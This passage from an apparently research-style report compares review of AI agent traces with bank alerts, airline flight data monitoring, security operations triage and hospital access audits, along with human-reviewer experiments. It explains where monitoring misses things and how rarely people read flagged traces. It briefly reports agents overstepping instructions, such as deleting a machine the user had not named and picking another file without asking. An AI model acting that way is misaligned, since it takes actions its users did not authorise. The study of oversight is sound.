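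Financial review also shows how badly chosen incentives can distort a reviewer's work. In *Testimony of Greg Baer*, the banking lobbyist told the US Senate in 2018 that examiners judged large banks by figures such as the number of alerts and reports, without considering whether the reports helped to catch anyone. A bank risks a heavy penalty for failing to report but pays little for a useless report, which the police then have to sort through. Suppose a report costs the bank $1,000 to prepare and a missed one would cost it $500,000. The bank should then report anything with more than a 0.2% chance of being criminal, even though 499 out of 500 reports at that threshold would be wrong.

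A reviewer model will behave in much the same way if its developer penalizes it for missed harms and ignores false alarms. The people who receive its flags then have to sort them, and may become less careful as they go. TD's managers had the opposite incentive, which was to hold down costs. In monitoring high-risk countries, they approved only changes to alert thresholds that would not increase the number of false alarms. Neither the number of flags nor the cost of reading them shows whether review is working. Card issuers learn from their customers which decisions were wrong, but an agent operator has to get that feedback by having people check some of the cleared traces as well as the flagged ones.

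## Evidence from flight data monitoring

Airlines review their work far more completely than banks do. In flight data monitoring, software checks the recordings from nearly every flight, and people follow up on what it flags. An airline therefore doesn't have to wait for a complaint or a tip to look for problems, but it must decide beforehand what the software should look for.

### From the recorder to the simulator

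Sensors on an airliner take hundreds of measurements throughout a flight, such as speed, height, engine power and flap positions. The crash recorder stores one copy, and a quick access recorder stores another, often more detailed. Ground staff collect this second copy on a memory card, or the aircraft sends it wirelessly after landing. *Flight Data Monitoring* (2025), the Hong Kong Civil Aviation Department's guide for airlines, describes what happens to the data after collection.

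Software converts the raw data into units such as feet and knots, then compares them with limits from the aircraft's manual and the airline's own procedures. Each departure from a limit is called an event. Many limits have several levels. For example, if the procedures require the flaps and landing gear to be set by 1,000 feet, the software can flag aircraft that are still not ready at 1,000, 800 and 600 feet.

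An analyst then checks whether the event really happened. For example, a sensor stuck at 1.3 times the force of gravity can make an ordinary landing look heavy. Analysts check whether related measurements agree, and they keep false events on file to improve the software. They also look for events the software missed. If a pilot reports an incident that the software didn't flag, the rule that should have caught it may be faulty. Airlines can test their rules by replaying old flights that contain known incidents.

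The data show what the aircraft did but often not why. To find out, the airline uses a trusted go-between, often called a gatekeeper, who can identify the crew and speak to them in confidence. The gatekeeper is usually a pilots' representative. Managers normally see the data without names.

In one case from the Hong Kong guide, a crew abandoned a landing and climbed away, but took over 30 seconds to raise the landing gear after moving the flaps. Because of this one recording, the airline added abandoned landings to the next simulator sessions for all its pilots. In those sessions, pilots easily forgot the gear if one of them missed the call that the aircraft was climbing. The guide gives no figures on whether the delays became rarer after the training.

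### One unstable approach

An approach is unstable if, for example, the aircraft is too fast or descending too steeply when it is close to the ground. An airliner approaching a runway at 140 knots on the usual three-degree slope descends at about 740 feet a minute. Suppose an airliner at that speed arrives too high and is descending at 1,400 feet a minute when it reaches 900 feet. At that rate it would hit the ground in less than 40 seconds.

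The flight is invented, but ARGUS's *FOQA Research Brief 2025* (2023) includes a sample policy that would flag it. The policy's limit is a descent faster than 1,200 feet a minute for four seconds, below 1,000 feet. If the aircraft exceeds this for six seconds, the manager of the monitoring programme gets an email. Smaller excesses only go into the statistics.

The analyst first confirms that the recorded height fell by about 140 feet in those six seconds, as it should have at that rate. The gatekeeper then calls the captain, who explains that air traffic control kept the aircraft high until late in the approach. If this has happened only once, a conversation may be enough. If it happened on 24 of the airline's last 600 landings at that airport, or 4%, compared with 0.5% elsewhere, the airline would suspect the arrival procedure rather than its pilots. It could change the procedure, then check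 whether the event becomes less common and whether the change has caused another problem, such as aircraft touching down too far along the runway.

### Rules and protection from punishment

ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, has long required flight data monitoring for airliners with a maximum take-off weight above 27,000 kg. ICAO's *Amendment 49 to Annex 6 Part I Related to FDAP* (2024) extends the requirement to aircraft above 15,000 kg that have more than 19 passenger seats and first receive a certificate of airworthiness in 2027 or later. Governments put these standards into national law and can depart from them if they notify ICAO. The programmes ICAO requires must be non-punitive and protect the people the data comes from.

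The European Union applies the 27,000 kg threshold to commercial airliners. Its aviation safety agency, EASA, found that the existing rules set no minimum performance for each step of monitoring and no minimum list of risks to cover. The *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/020/R* (2025) introduces both, which take effect two years after publication.

EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Part-SPA* (2025) shows how a regulator can guard against gaps in the monitoring of offshore helicopters. An operator with 20 or more of these helicopters should have usable data from at least 80% of their flights, and a smaller operator from at least 60%. An operator with many helicopters could meet that target while never recording a particular helicopter, so the operator must also notice within 22 days, or before ten more flights, if any individual helicopter stops supplying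 data. It then has up to 120 days to fix the fault, which is a long time to leave a helicopter unmonitored.

In the United States, monitoring is voluntary. FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance*, guidance from the US regulator, says that an operator can run a programme without approval but needs approval to receive legal protection. Under FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001), the regulator may not use data from an approved programme to penalize the operator or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. A separate order, FAA's *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance Information as Protected from Public Disclosure* (2022), prevents the public release of information the agency receives from these programmes.

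The Hong Kong Civil Aviation Department also limits the protection. It allows airlines to act against a crew for gross negligence, and to identify a crew if there would otherwise be a continuing, unacceptable danger. It recommends agreeing on the procedure in advance, with the pilots' representatives involved. An airline can also retrain a pilot, but should do so discreetly and not as discipline. These arrangements make it easier for pilots to explain their mistakes, and the airline needs those explanations to know what to change.

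### The recorder at Bedford

On 31 May 2014 a Gulfstream G-IV business jet failed to take off from Bedford, Massachusetts, ran off the end of the runway and caught fire. All seven people on board died. *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015), by the US accident investigation agency NTSB, found that the pilots had left on the gust lock, which holds the control surfaces still so that wind can't damage them while the jet is parked. The pilots should have moved each control through its full range before take-off, which would have revealed that the controls were locked.

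The memory card in the jet's quick access recorder held data from 176 take-offs by the same two pilots over nine months. They had completed the check before two of the 175 take-offs that preceded the accident, and had done part of it before another 16. The company had no monitoring programme, and nobody had been reading the card. One of the two pilots was the chief pilot, who was responsible for making sure that crews followed procedures.

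Even a very small sample would probably have revealed the habit. A reviewer who picked one of those 175 flights at random would have had a 99% chance of finding an incomplete check. Reviewing each flight with a probability of only 1% would have given an 82% chance of finding at least one incomplete check.

Other kinds of oversight had missed the skipped control checks. The company passed safety audits in 2010 and 2012, but the 2012 auditor watched no flights because none were scheduled. Both pilots trained regularly in simulators. A contract pilot who had flown with one of them several years earlier remembered him checking the controls before every flight. He may have been more careful with an outsider, or he may have started skipping the check later. The NTSB thought the two men had probably become complacent after years of flying almost exclusively with each other, and doubted that an observer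 on board would necessarily have seen how often they skipped the check.

A live safeguard, the mechanical interlock on the throttle levers, also failed. With the gust lock on, it should have stopped the levers after 6 degrees of travel, too little for the jet to gain much speed. Investigators found that the levers on nine other G-IVs could move three to four times as far. Gulfstream had used engineering drawings to demonstrate the design to regulators, and nobody had tested whether it worked. A working interlock would most likely have prevented the accident. Reviewing the recordings could not have stopped a take-off with the controls locked, though it could have corrected the pilots' habit months earlier.

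### How common the missed checks were

The investigators asked the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA) to find out whether other crews skipped the check. NBAA's *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016) covers 143,756 flights by 379 aircraft from 2013 to 2015. Crews did only part of the check on 15.6% of flights and none of it on 2.0%.

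All of these flights came from operators that already monitored their flight data, which only about 1% of business aircraft operators did. Crews at other operators may well skip the check more often. Although the recordings showed whether crews had done the check, the NTSB found no figures on how often they skipped it in any type of business aircraft. Some operators may have had their own rule for detecting skipped checks, but evidently nobody had added up the results.

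NBAA also found that the share of flights with no check at all fell from an average of 2.80% before the accident to 1.47% after the investigators' preliminary report, then returned to about 2% by the end of 2015. Partial checks, which were much more common, did not change significantly. Overall, 17.66% of flights broke the rule before the final accident report came out and 17.58% in the three months after.

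The trend has no comparison group. The share of flights with no check peaked at 6.29% in January 2013, well over a year before the accident, so some of the later fall may have had another cause. The before-and-after comparison also tests the effect of news about an accident, which seems to have been small and temporary. It doesn't test the effect of monitoring, which would let an operator tell its own crews how often they skip the check.

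It is harder to establish whether monitoring makes flying safer. ICAO's impact assessment for its 2024 amendment lists a "positive benefit" for safety but gives no figure. Airlines adopted monitoring over decades in which aircraft, training and cockpit warnings also improved, so a falling accident rate doesn't show how much monitoring contributed. A better test would compare similar operators that introduced monitoring at different times.

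There is also evidence that measuring a fault doesn't remove it. Airlines routinely monitor for unstable approaches, and most require pilots to abandon them. Yet according to figures from 2011 that the NTSB cites, crews continued 97% of them to a landing. Years of recording had not made pilots follow the rule, though the figure doesn't show whether unstable approaches had become rarer.

### What preset limits miss

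A preset limit detects only the problem it was written to detect. EASA cites two incidents that exposed a missing limit. After a serious incident involving an Airbus A340 at Bogotá in March 2017, French investigators recommended that European airlines start monitoring take-off performance, or at least flag unusually long take-offs. British investigators made a similar recommendation after a serious incident involving a Boeing 737 in Finland in December 2021. The airlines' recorders already held much of the necessary data.

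One remedy is to keep some measurements from every flight, including flights that broke no limit. An airline can then see touchdowns gradually moving further along the runway months before any of them triggers an event. Someone still has to choose which measurements to keep and then review them.

Anomaly detection looks for unusual flights without a list of faults. A typical method turns each flight into a long series of numbers, such as its speed and height at fixed points before landing. It then groups similar flights and scores each flight by its distance from the nearest group. People review the flights with the highest scores. Many of these will be harmless, because bad weather or an unfamiliar airport also makes a flight unusual. An airline with 100,000 flights a year that flagged the most unusual 1% would have 1,000 flights to review.

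The method also treats common behaviour as normal, which would have been a serious weakness at Bedford. A system trained only on that jet's flights would have classed the missing checks as normal, because nearly every flight lacked a complete check. In the recordings that investigators examined, the elevators, which raise and lower the nose, began to move at 60 to 80 knots on every take-off except the last, so the accident flight would have been the anomaly.

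Comparing the jet with other business aircraft would have worked better, because only 2% of flights in the NBAA study had no check. Partial checks, at nearly 16%, would probably still have been too common to stand out. A simple rule would have caught both missing and partial checks. Anomaly detection is therefore most useful for finding rare faults that nobody has thought of, and is a poor substitute for writing down what the crew must do.

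### Which conditions hold for agent traces

Airlines can screen nearly every flight because the recordings are numbers in a fixed format, pilots and managers largely agree on the limits, and checking the recordings against those limits takes very little work. Agent traces only partly meet these conditions.

Tool calls have a fairly regular format, so software can read which account an agent used, what it deleted and whether its permission checks were on, much as it reads the position of the landing gear. But the limit on what an agent may do often depends on the user's instruction, which is ordinary prose. A descent of 1,400 feet a minute close to the ground is too fast whoever is flying, whereas deleting machine 6 in OpenAI's cleanup job was wrong because the user had named other machines. A fixed rule can't reliably catch such errors because people phrase requests in so many ways.

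Operators can move some of this work to cheap software by setting their own fixed limits. If an agent may delete only machines with a particular label, a simple rule can check every deletion for that label. The Bedford case suggests starting with the duties everyone already agrees on, because people may be neglecting those too.

Agents also change faster than aircraft. An airline may fly the same aircraft type for twenty years and learn what its normal flights look like, but a developer may replace an agent's model within months, and the new model may do the same tasks quite differently. Anomaly scores based on the old model's traces could then flag a lot of harmless work, or fail to distinguish a new fault from the other changes.

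Flight data monitoring and agent log review differ most in how much people check after the first screen. EASA wants offshore helicopter operators to validate at least 80% of significant events within 15 days. At Anthropic, people read about one flagged trace in 2,000. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since "significant" covers only the worst departures from procedure and Anthropic's flags presumably include many minor ones. Still, helicopter operators set their limits so that people can look into most of the serious events. An agent operator could do the same for a narrow class of serious flags, even if people can't read the rest.

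Airlines also benefit from reviewing flights for precursors, which are departures from procedure that usually do no harm but make an accident more likely. Fatal accidents are too rare to learn from by sampling, but incomplete control checks were so common in the NBAA data that a random sample of 16 flights would have had a 95% chance of including one. The equivalent for agents might be a run in which the agent can't find the file it was told to change and picks another without asking. It may usually guess correctly, so nobody complains. Counting these guesses in a modest sample of runs would be enough to show how often an agent takes the risk that went wrong in the cleanup job.

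A gatekeeper could help reviewers get explanations from the people who set up the runs. An employee who doesn't expect punishment is more likely to explain, for example, how the outdated instructions in Anthropic's deleted-jobs case got there.

The 15 days that EASA allows would be far too long for many agent failures. A steep approach that ends in a safe landing does no further damage before the recording is reviewed, so a late review can still improve later flights. But a very heavy landing may have weakened the aircraft, so the Hong Kong Civil Aviation Department recommends replaying the data and making a basic check before the next flight where practicable. A leaked password or a deletion script that is still running is more like the heavy landing, and an operator would need to screen for such failures within minutes or block them.

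## Evidence from security log triage

Intruders in a computer network try to hide, whereas airline crews mostly have no reason to hide a bad landing from the recorder. The people looking for intruders have to search logs of activity that is nearly all harmless. Many organizations give this job to a security operations centre (SOC), a team that watches their computers and networks for attacks.

### From log to investigation

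A security operations center (SOC) collects logs from servers, laptops and network equipment in one searchable system. Detection rules raise an alert when something in the logs matches, for example when one computer contacts hundreds of others within seconds. The alerts go into a queue. A first-line analyst opens as many as time allows, and either closes each one or passes it to a more experienced colleague, who works out what happened. When the team learns of a new warning sign, such as an internet address that attackers use, it can also search old logs for it, which is called a retrospective hunt.

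Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, reconstruct one attack on NCSA, a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois. At 3:42 one morning in November 2021, an attacker got into a database server through a username that had no password. No rule detected the break-in. Two minutes later the attacker downloaded three files and began using the server to scan other computers, which raised the first alert. By the time an analyst noticed and cut the server off at 7:11, it had set off 1,100 alerts. Six weeks later the SOC recovered a copy of the server to examine.

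The researchers then searched that year's connection logs for the attacker's address. The attacker had scanned the network on five days about a month earlier, and the scans had raised five alerts that did not stand out from the rest. If the attacker had stayed quiet after breaking in, the SOC might not have noticed the intrusion.

### What the false alarms are

The figure in the title of *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) was one analyst's estimate, though people in the field often repeat that 99% of security alerts are false. The researchers surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21. One survey participant said that 1 alert in 100 was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200.

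Most of the "false" alerts were what one interviewee called benign triggers. The rule had matched what it was written to match, but the activity was legitimate. One SOC's customer sells a product called a drop table, apparently a folding side table. "Drop table" is also a database command that deletes data, so every sale sets off an alarm for a database attack. The SOC can't switch the rule off, because a real attacker might use the same words.

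Yang and colleagues measured how common each kind of alert was at NCSA. The table covers December 2020 to July 2022.

| Cause of the alert | Example | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | The database break-in | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack | An outsider scans the network and a filter blocks the address | 3,948,645 | 27.4% |
| Benign trigger | A security firm tests the network at NCSA's request | 7,057,012 | 48.9% |
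| Unknown | | 3,422,763 | 23.7% |

Even the 0.01% figure overstates how easy the attacks were to spot, because the database break-in produced 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts from known successful attacks. The other two known successful attacks from that period produced 13 of the 14.4 million alerts, about one in a million.

Automatic blocking handled 45% of the alerts and left about 13,800 a day for a team of nine. If the team had split these evenly and spent one minute on each, every member would have had more than 25 hours of work a day.

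Reducing the number of alerts can also remove information. To save space, NCSA's monitoring tool merges many scans by one attacker into a single alert, which leaves out the addresses of the computers scanned. The researchers had to recover these from connection logs that NCSA deletes after two years. SOCs add exceptions to their rules to silence false alarms, and *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that these exceptions accumulate and persist. An exception that made sense when someone added it could later hide an attack.

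The network alerts also missed 4 of NCSA's 11 known successful attacks between 2018 and 2022. Account owners reported two of these, and the SOC learned of the other two through other tools or outside contacts. Most of the missed attacks were quiet, such as the theft of a few credentials or documents. After one intruder used NCSA's computers to mine cryptocurrency, the SOC added a rule that later caught someone else doing the same. These figures come from one research centre with an unusually open network, and they exclude any attacks that nobody noticed.

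A security operations center (SOC) can estimate what it misses by planting artificial attacks in its data, much as agent developers use planted test cases. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) describes a way to inject these attacks and score analysts on whether they correctly report the attacker, the victim and the steps of the attack.

### How long discovery takes

Google's security company Mandiant investigates breaches for clients. In its 2025 cases, the median time from break-in to discovery was 14 days, up from 11 the year before, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026). The median was 146 days in 2015, according to Briefly's *M-Trends 2026*, a news summary of the report.

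In 52% of the 2025 cases, the victims found the intrusion themselves. Outsiders told them in 34%, and the attackers did in the other 14%. The median time to discovery was nine days when victims found the intrusion themselves and 25 days when outsiders told them, according to longform.social.

The improvement since 2015 doesn't necessarily mean that SOCs have become ten times faster. Ransomware attackers have to reveal themselves to demand payment, and in 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases the victim learned of the intrusion from them. If such attacks become more common, the median falls even without better detection. These announcements can't explain the whole drop, though. Even if the 14% of intrusions that attackers announced were the quickest to be discovered, leaving them out would only move the median to what is now the 57th percentile. But criminals who want quick payment also tend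 to work fast and noisily, which shortens the time to discovery however the victim finds out. Mandiant's mix of clients also changes, and the data leave out intrusions that nobody has discovered.

The figures are much worse for intruders who want to stay hidden. The median was 122 days in espionage cases and cases where North Koreans got themselves hired as remote IT workers, which is not far below the median for all cases in 2015.

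Some attacks now move too fast for any later review to stop them. Often one criminal group breaks in and hands over to another, which carries out the main attack. The median time between the break-in and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

Discovery also depends on when people are at work. At NCSA, attacks began more often outside working hours, but the SOC made most of its discoveries during working hours, with a peak between 8 and 10 in the morning. It made the fewest on Sundays. A company whose agents work through the night could expect a similar delay if nobody reviews its flags until morning.

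Once a team finds an intrusion, it still has to work out what happened and repair the damage. NCSA's investigations took an average of 53 days across 28 attacks with usable dates. ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* reports that data breaches in IBM's 2026 study took a mean of 247 days to identify and contain. IBM's figure isn't comparable with Mandiant's 14 days, because it includes containment and because a few very long cases can raise a mean a lot.

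### An ignored alarm and a search of old logs

In 2013 attackers broke into the network of the American retailer Target and installed malware to steal customers' card data. As Alahmadi and colleagues recount, Target had bought a $1.6 million detection system from the security company FireEye a few months earlier, and the system detected the malware. Target's SOC in Bangalore saw the alarm and passed it to the SOC in Minneapolis, which did nothing. The system could also have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had switched that function off. Many SOCs avoid automatic responses because a false alarm could interrupt the business. A more sensitive detector would not have helped Target, because the failure came after the alarm had been raised and passed on.

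The SolarWinds case shows how old logs can help uncover an intrusion that every alarm missed. In December 2020 FireEye discovered that spies had entered its network through an update to Orion, SolarWinds's network management program. The spies, whom the US government later identified as Russian intelligence, had hidden a backdoor in updates released from March onwards, and up to 18,000 customers had installed one. The updates carried SolarWinds's genuine digital signature, so customers had little reason to suspect them. FireEye published the internet domain that the backdoor contacted, and customers could then search their old logs for it. Those with nine months of logs could check back to the first infected update, but those with only 90 days could check back only to mid-September. A match showed that the backdoor had run, but customers needed other logs to find out whether the spies had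 used it.

Many organizations would still have trouble with such a search. Mandiant reports that intrusions involving the BRICKSTORM backdoor went undiscovered for an average of 393 days, so a company that keeps logs for the usual 90 days can't see how the intruder got in. Some intruders also erase logs or turn off logging, so Mandiant recommends raising an alarm when a log unexpectedly stops.

### Hospital records

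Hospitals let staff open far more patient records than they need, because patients may be harmed if a doctor can't open their records in an emergency. Hospitals log this access and look for snooping later. *Auditing Access to Electronic Medical Record*, from the privacy office at UNC Health, describes software that combines staff data with access logs to flag employees who look up coworkers, relatives, neighbours or well-known people.

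Fabbri and LeFevre (2011), in *Explanation-Based Auditing*, took the opposite approach and tried to explain away the legitimate accesses. If Alice had an appointment with Dr. Dave, the appointment explains why he opened her record. If Nurse Nick works with Dr. Dave, the appointment explains Nick's access too. An explanation is a chain of database entries linking the patient to the employee. The hospital's database didn't show who worked together, so Fabbri and LeFevre inferred teams from which employees opened the same patients' records.

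In a test on a week of data from the University of Michigan's hospitals, the method explained over 94% of about 4.5 million accesses. The remaining 6% or so would still be about 270,000 accesses a week, far too many for people to check individually.

The 94% also overstates how well the method works, because most accesses were repeats and the method treats a repeat as explained by the earlier access. Direct links such as appointments explained only 11% of employees' first accesses to a patient's record. Adding laboratory, medication and X-ray records, along with the inferred teams, raised this to 73%. But the broader rules also explained more of the fake accesses that the researchers had made by pairing employees and patients at random. Real snooping may be harder than these fakes to distinguish from legitimate access, because an employee may look up a colleague who is a patient on the same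 ward.

Suspicious accesses are harder to explain. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Auditing Rules for Electronic Health Record Systems* (2018) examined 8 million accesses from one week. Some matched high-risk patterns, such as opening a relative's or coworker's record, and five simple clinical reasons explained between 16% and 43% of these.

Acting on what an audit finds seems to greatly reduce repeat offences. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) followed 444 employees of an academic medical centre whose monitoring system had detected them opening records without permission. The centre emailed 219 of them that night to say it had noticed, and did not email the other 225. Over the seven months of the trial, 4 of the warned employees (2%) opened records without permission again, compared with 90 of the others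 (40%).

The researchers call the trial nonrandomized, although they describe the choice of whom to warn as random. One of them works for Protenus, which sells this kind of monitoring. Still, the difference is too large to dismiss easily. It shows that a prompt warning stops people who have been caught from reoffending. This fits the deterrence evidence from tax and corruption audits, but the trial does not show that auditing prevents first offences. An operator could send similar warnings to employees who run agents carelessly.

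In the trial, the unwarned employees committed 326 further violations, and 313 of these involved the same patient as before. A rule that treats every repeat access as legitimate would have cleared 96% of the violations. An auditor could avoid this by accepting a repeat access only if the first access had its own explanation.

### AI models as first-line analysts

An AI model that triages alerts does much the same job as a reviewer model that reads agent traces. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) divides the job among several agents. One examines the sequence of activity behind the alert, others query outside systems for evidence, and another weighs the findings and gives a decision with reasons that a person can check. The design reflects how analysts work, since an alert seldom contains enough information for a decision.

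*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) measured accuracy on two public data sets. One had 100 alerts, 50 of them real attacks, and the other had 35 alerts, 5 of them real attacks.

| Model | Attacks caught, larger set | False alarms dismissed, larger set | Attacks caught, smaller set | False alarms dismissed, smaller set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 4 of 5 | 30 of 30 |
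| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 | 4 of 5 | 27 of 30 |

These are good scores, and both models are more than a year old. But real attacks are far rarer in a SOC's queue than in this test. Claude treated 7 of the 80 false alarms as real. At that rate, it would pass on about 1,200 of the 13,800 alerts that NCSA's team faced each day. GPT-5 correctly dismissed all 80, but by the rule of thumb for clean samples, we can only say that its error rate is probably below about 4%, which could still mean more than 500 wrong flags a day. Yang and colleagues also point out that public data sets tend to contain simulated attacks and few of the benign triggers and failed attacks that fill a real queue.

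Human analysts also make mistakes. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test for AI agents that investigate security incidents, estimates that experienced analysts catch 85–90% of real attacks and correctly dismiss 70–80% of false alarms. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 SOC employees real alarms from their own workplace. The employees judged 83% of them correctly but could hardly ever justify their judgments correctly. Training or grading an AI model on analysts' written reasons may therefore teach it poor reasoning, even when the analysts' decisions were right.

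There is much less evidence that AI triage saves time. In a test described in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), an AI model cut average triage time from 7.5 to 6.0 minutes and caught an attack that fixed rules had missed. But the test used six artificial alerts and simulated times, so it shows little about a working security operations center. Another survey, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), concludes that "algorithmic progress has outpaced operational validation" in this field.

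### Ranking, context and old traces

When a team has more flags than it can read, the order of the queue matters more than its length. Halving NCSA's 13,800 daily alerts would still leave far too many, but moving a real attack into the top 20 would let an analyst find it that morning. The database server would have been easy to rank highly because it set off 1,100 alerts in a four-hour window in which the average computer set off 0.14.

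Yang and colleagues also tried a score that doesn't depend on alert volume. They gave rarer types of alert more points, then added up the points for the different types each computer set off in a day. The three successful attacks they could test all scored unusually high, but three cases examined after the fact can't show how many harmless computers would score just as high. An agent operator could score each run the same way instead of queueing its flags separately. A run in which an agent searches for passwords, changes a logging setting and contacts an unfamiliar server would then rank above one that sets off a single common flag many times.

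Knowing who produced flagged activity, and why, helps reviewers dismiss harmless flags quickly. In Anthropic's search of its contractors' conversations, this information explained nearly all of the flags. But it is easy to lose. The most persistent "attacker" in NCSA's data, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the SOC had set up to test the blocking system and never documented. Operators could keep a list of planned tests and attach it to the flags. They should still read a sample of the flags attributed to those tests, because an attacker who took over a test account would otherwise escape review.

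Reviewers can use old traces to answer questions that nobody thought to ask when the agent ran. In March 2020, no SolarWinds customer could have written a rule for a domain that nobody knew was malicious. A developer may likewise learn months later that a certain prompt included a false sentence saying that agents had no internet access. To find every run that received the prompt, the developer would need the original traces, because a reviewer model's flags and summaries would probably omit that sentence, just as NCSA's merged alerts omitted the addresses of the computers scanned.

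## Tests of people as reviewers of agent traces

A person usually has to decide what a trace shows, however well software ranks the flags. People tend to miss things they seldom see, and experiments with agents' work suggest that people also accept many plausible mistakes even when mistakes are common.

### Why people miss rare targets

In a typical visual search experiment, people look at cluttered images and say whether each one contains a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. In 2005 Wolfe and colleagues varied the share of images that contained a target. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images had one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect.

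*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes later studies that found the effect in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers watching for hazards. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. Rarity may not explain all of those misses, since some tumours and weapons are hard to see even when they are common.

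One explanation is that people who seldom see a target demand stronger evidence before they report one, which psychologists call a criterion shift. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) examine this shift in a meta-analysis, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. Another explanation is that people stop paying attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

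The effect is hard to remove. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including making people slow down and having two people search together. The only one that helped was short bursts of searching in which targets were common and people were told whether they had been right, but it also increased false alarms. More recently, *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reported that rewarding some targets more than others helped people find the rare ones, though rarity still affected performance more than reward did.

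An operator could adapt the bursts by occasionally giving reviewers a batch with many planted test cases, then telling them what they missed. Whether this would work is uncertain, because the experiments used images that people can judge in seconds, while a trace takes minutes to understand.

### How many errors people catch

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people a coding agent and six short Python tasks each. The agent's code was correct on two tasks and visibly failed the automatic checks on two others. On the remaining two, the code passed the checks but contained a hidden defect. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

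Participants fixed the hidden defect on 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. On 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to fix it, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Most of them had tried to check the code. One task was to total a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. On 23 of the 71 tasks, participants made only generic checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own code. On 35, they produced evidence that exposed the defect, but on five of those they didn't realize what it meant.

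Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. The success rate rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after participants had seen how their earlier solutions had performed. That fits the laboratory finding that feedback helps, although practice may explain some of the improvement.

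These participants could edit the code and question the agent, which someone reading an old trace can't do. Three studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) come closer to after-the-fact review. In the third, 12 employees of a large technology company each judged eight finished runs by a web-browsing agent, half of which had produced a wrong answer. For four runs they saw the usual list of steps and screenshots. For the other four, a new display also listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence.

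Participants judged 73% of the runs correctly with the usual display and 77% with the new one, and took just under four minutes per run with either. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) with each display. The new display improved accuracy only by reducing the number of correct answers they rejected, from two to none. It also raised their average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer, from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7.

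In an earlier study by the same researchers, 12 people judged an agent's answers using three kinds of summary. They recognized 39% of the wrong answers as wrong with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. But each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap.

Experts do much better at sorting benchmark records into safe and unsafe. In *AgentAuditor* (2025), five specialists in AI safety and security labelled 300 agent records after standardized training. Across six benchmarks, their average recall ranged from 93% to 99% and their precision from 93% to 100%. The research team produced the reference labels for five of the benchmarks, so the scores partly measure agreement with that team.

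The scores also imply that about half of the records were unsafe and that the experts wrongly flagged about 4% of the safe ones. If only 1% of traces were harmful, only about one flag in five would be correct at the same error rates. Reviewers might also miss a larger share of the harmful traces, if rarity affects them as it affects people searching images.

Nobody seems to have measured how often people catch harmful actions in real traces, where such actions are rare. The experiments above don't establish that rate, because a deleted database may be easier to notice than an ignored refund, and a disguised attack may be harder to notice.

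### Reading time and agreement

The best figures on reading time come from researchers who label traces to build benchmarks. For *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) had four people with experience in software engineering and debugging mark every error in 148 traces. Each trace took about 30 minutes if the agent had been researching a question and 40 if it had been repairing code. Four rounds of checking brought the total to roughly two hours per trace.

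The research traces averaged about 287,000 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 200,000 words, which would take over 13 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Raw traces repeat a lot of text, but the annotators presumably skimmed or skipped much of the rest too.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pace. Three experts together spent 84 hours on 184 failures by teams of agents, or about 27 minutes per failure. They knew that each run had failed and had to decide which agent and step were responsible. Even so, they were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels.

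How much readers agree depends on what they have to judge. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka, 2026), agents solved arithmetic problems with a calculator that sometimes gave wrong results. In one trace, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3, and the agent continued with 6 without comment. The automatic labels recorded that the agent had recovered from the error but not that it had verified the result, because the verification rule required a repeated calculation. The same rule credited agents with verification when they were stuck in a loop.

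Two people who could not see the automatic labels then read 40 randomly chosen traces. They agreed on all 40 about whether the final answer was correct, but on only 30 about whether the agent had genuinely verified its work. If they had answered the verification question at random, each saying yes as often as they actually did, they would have agreed on about 26.

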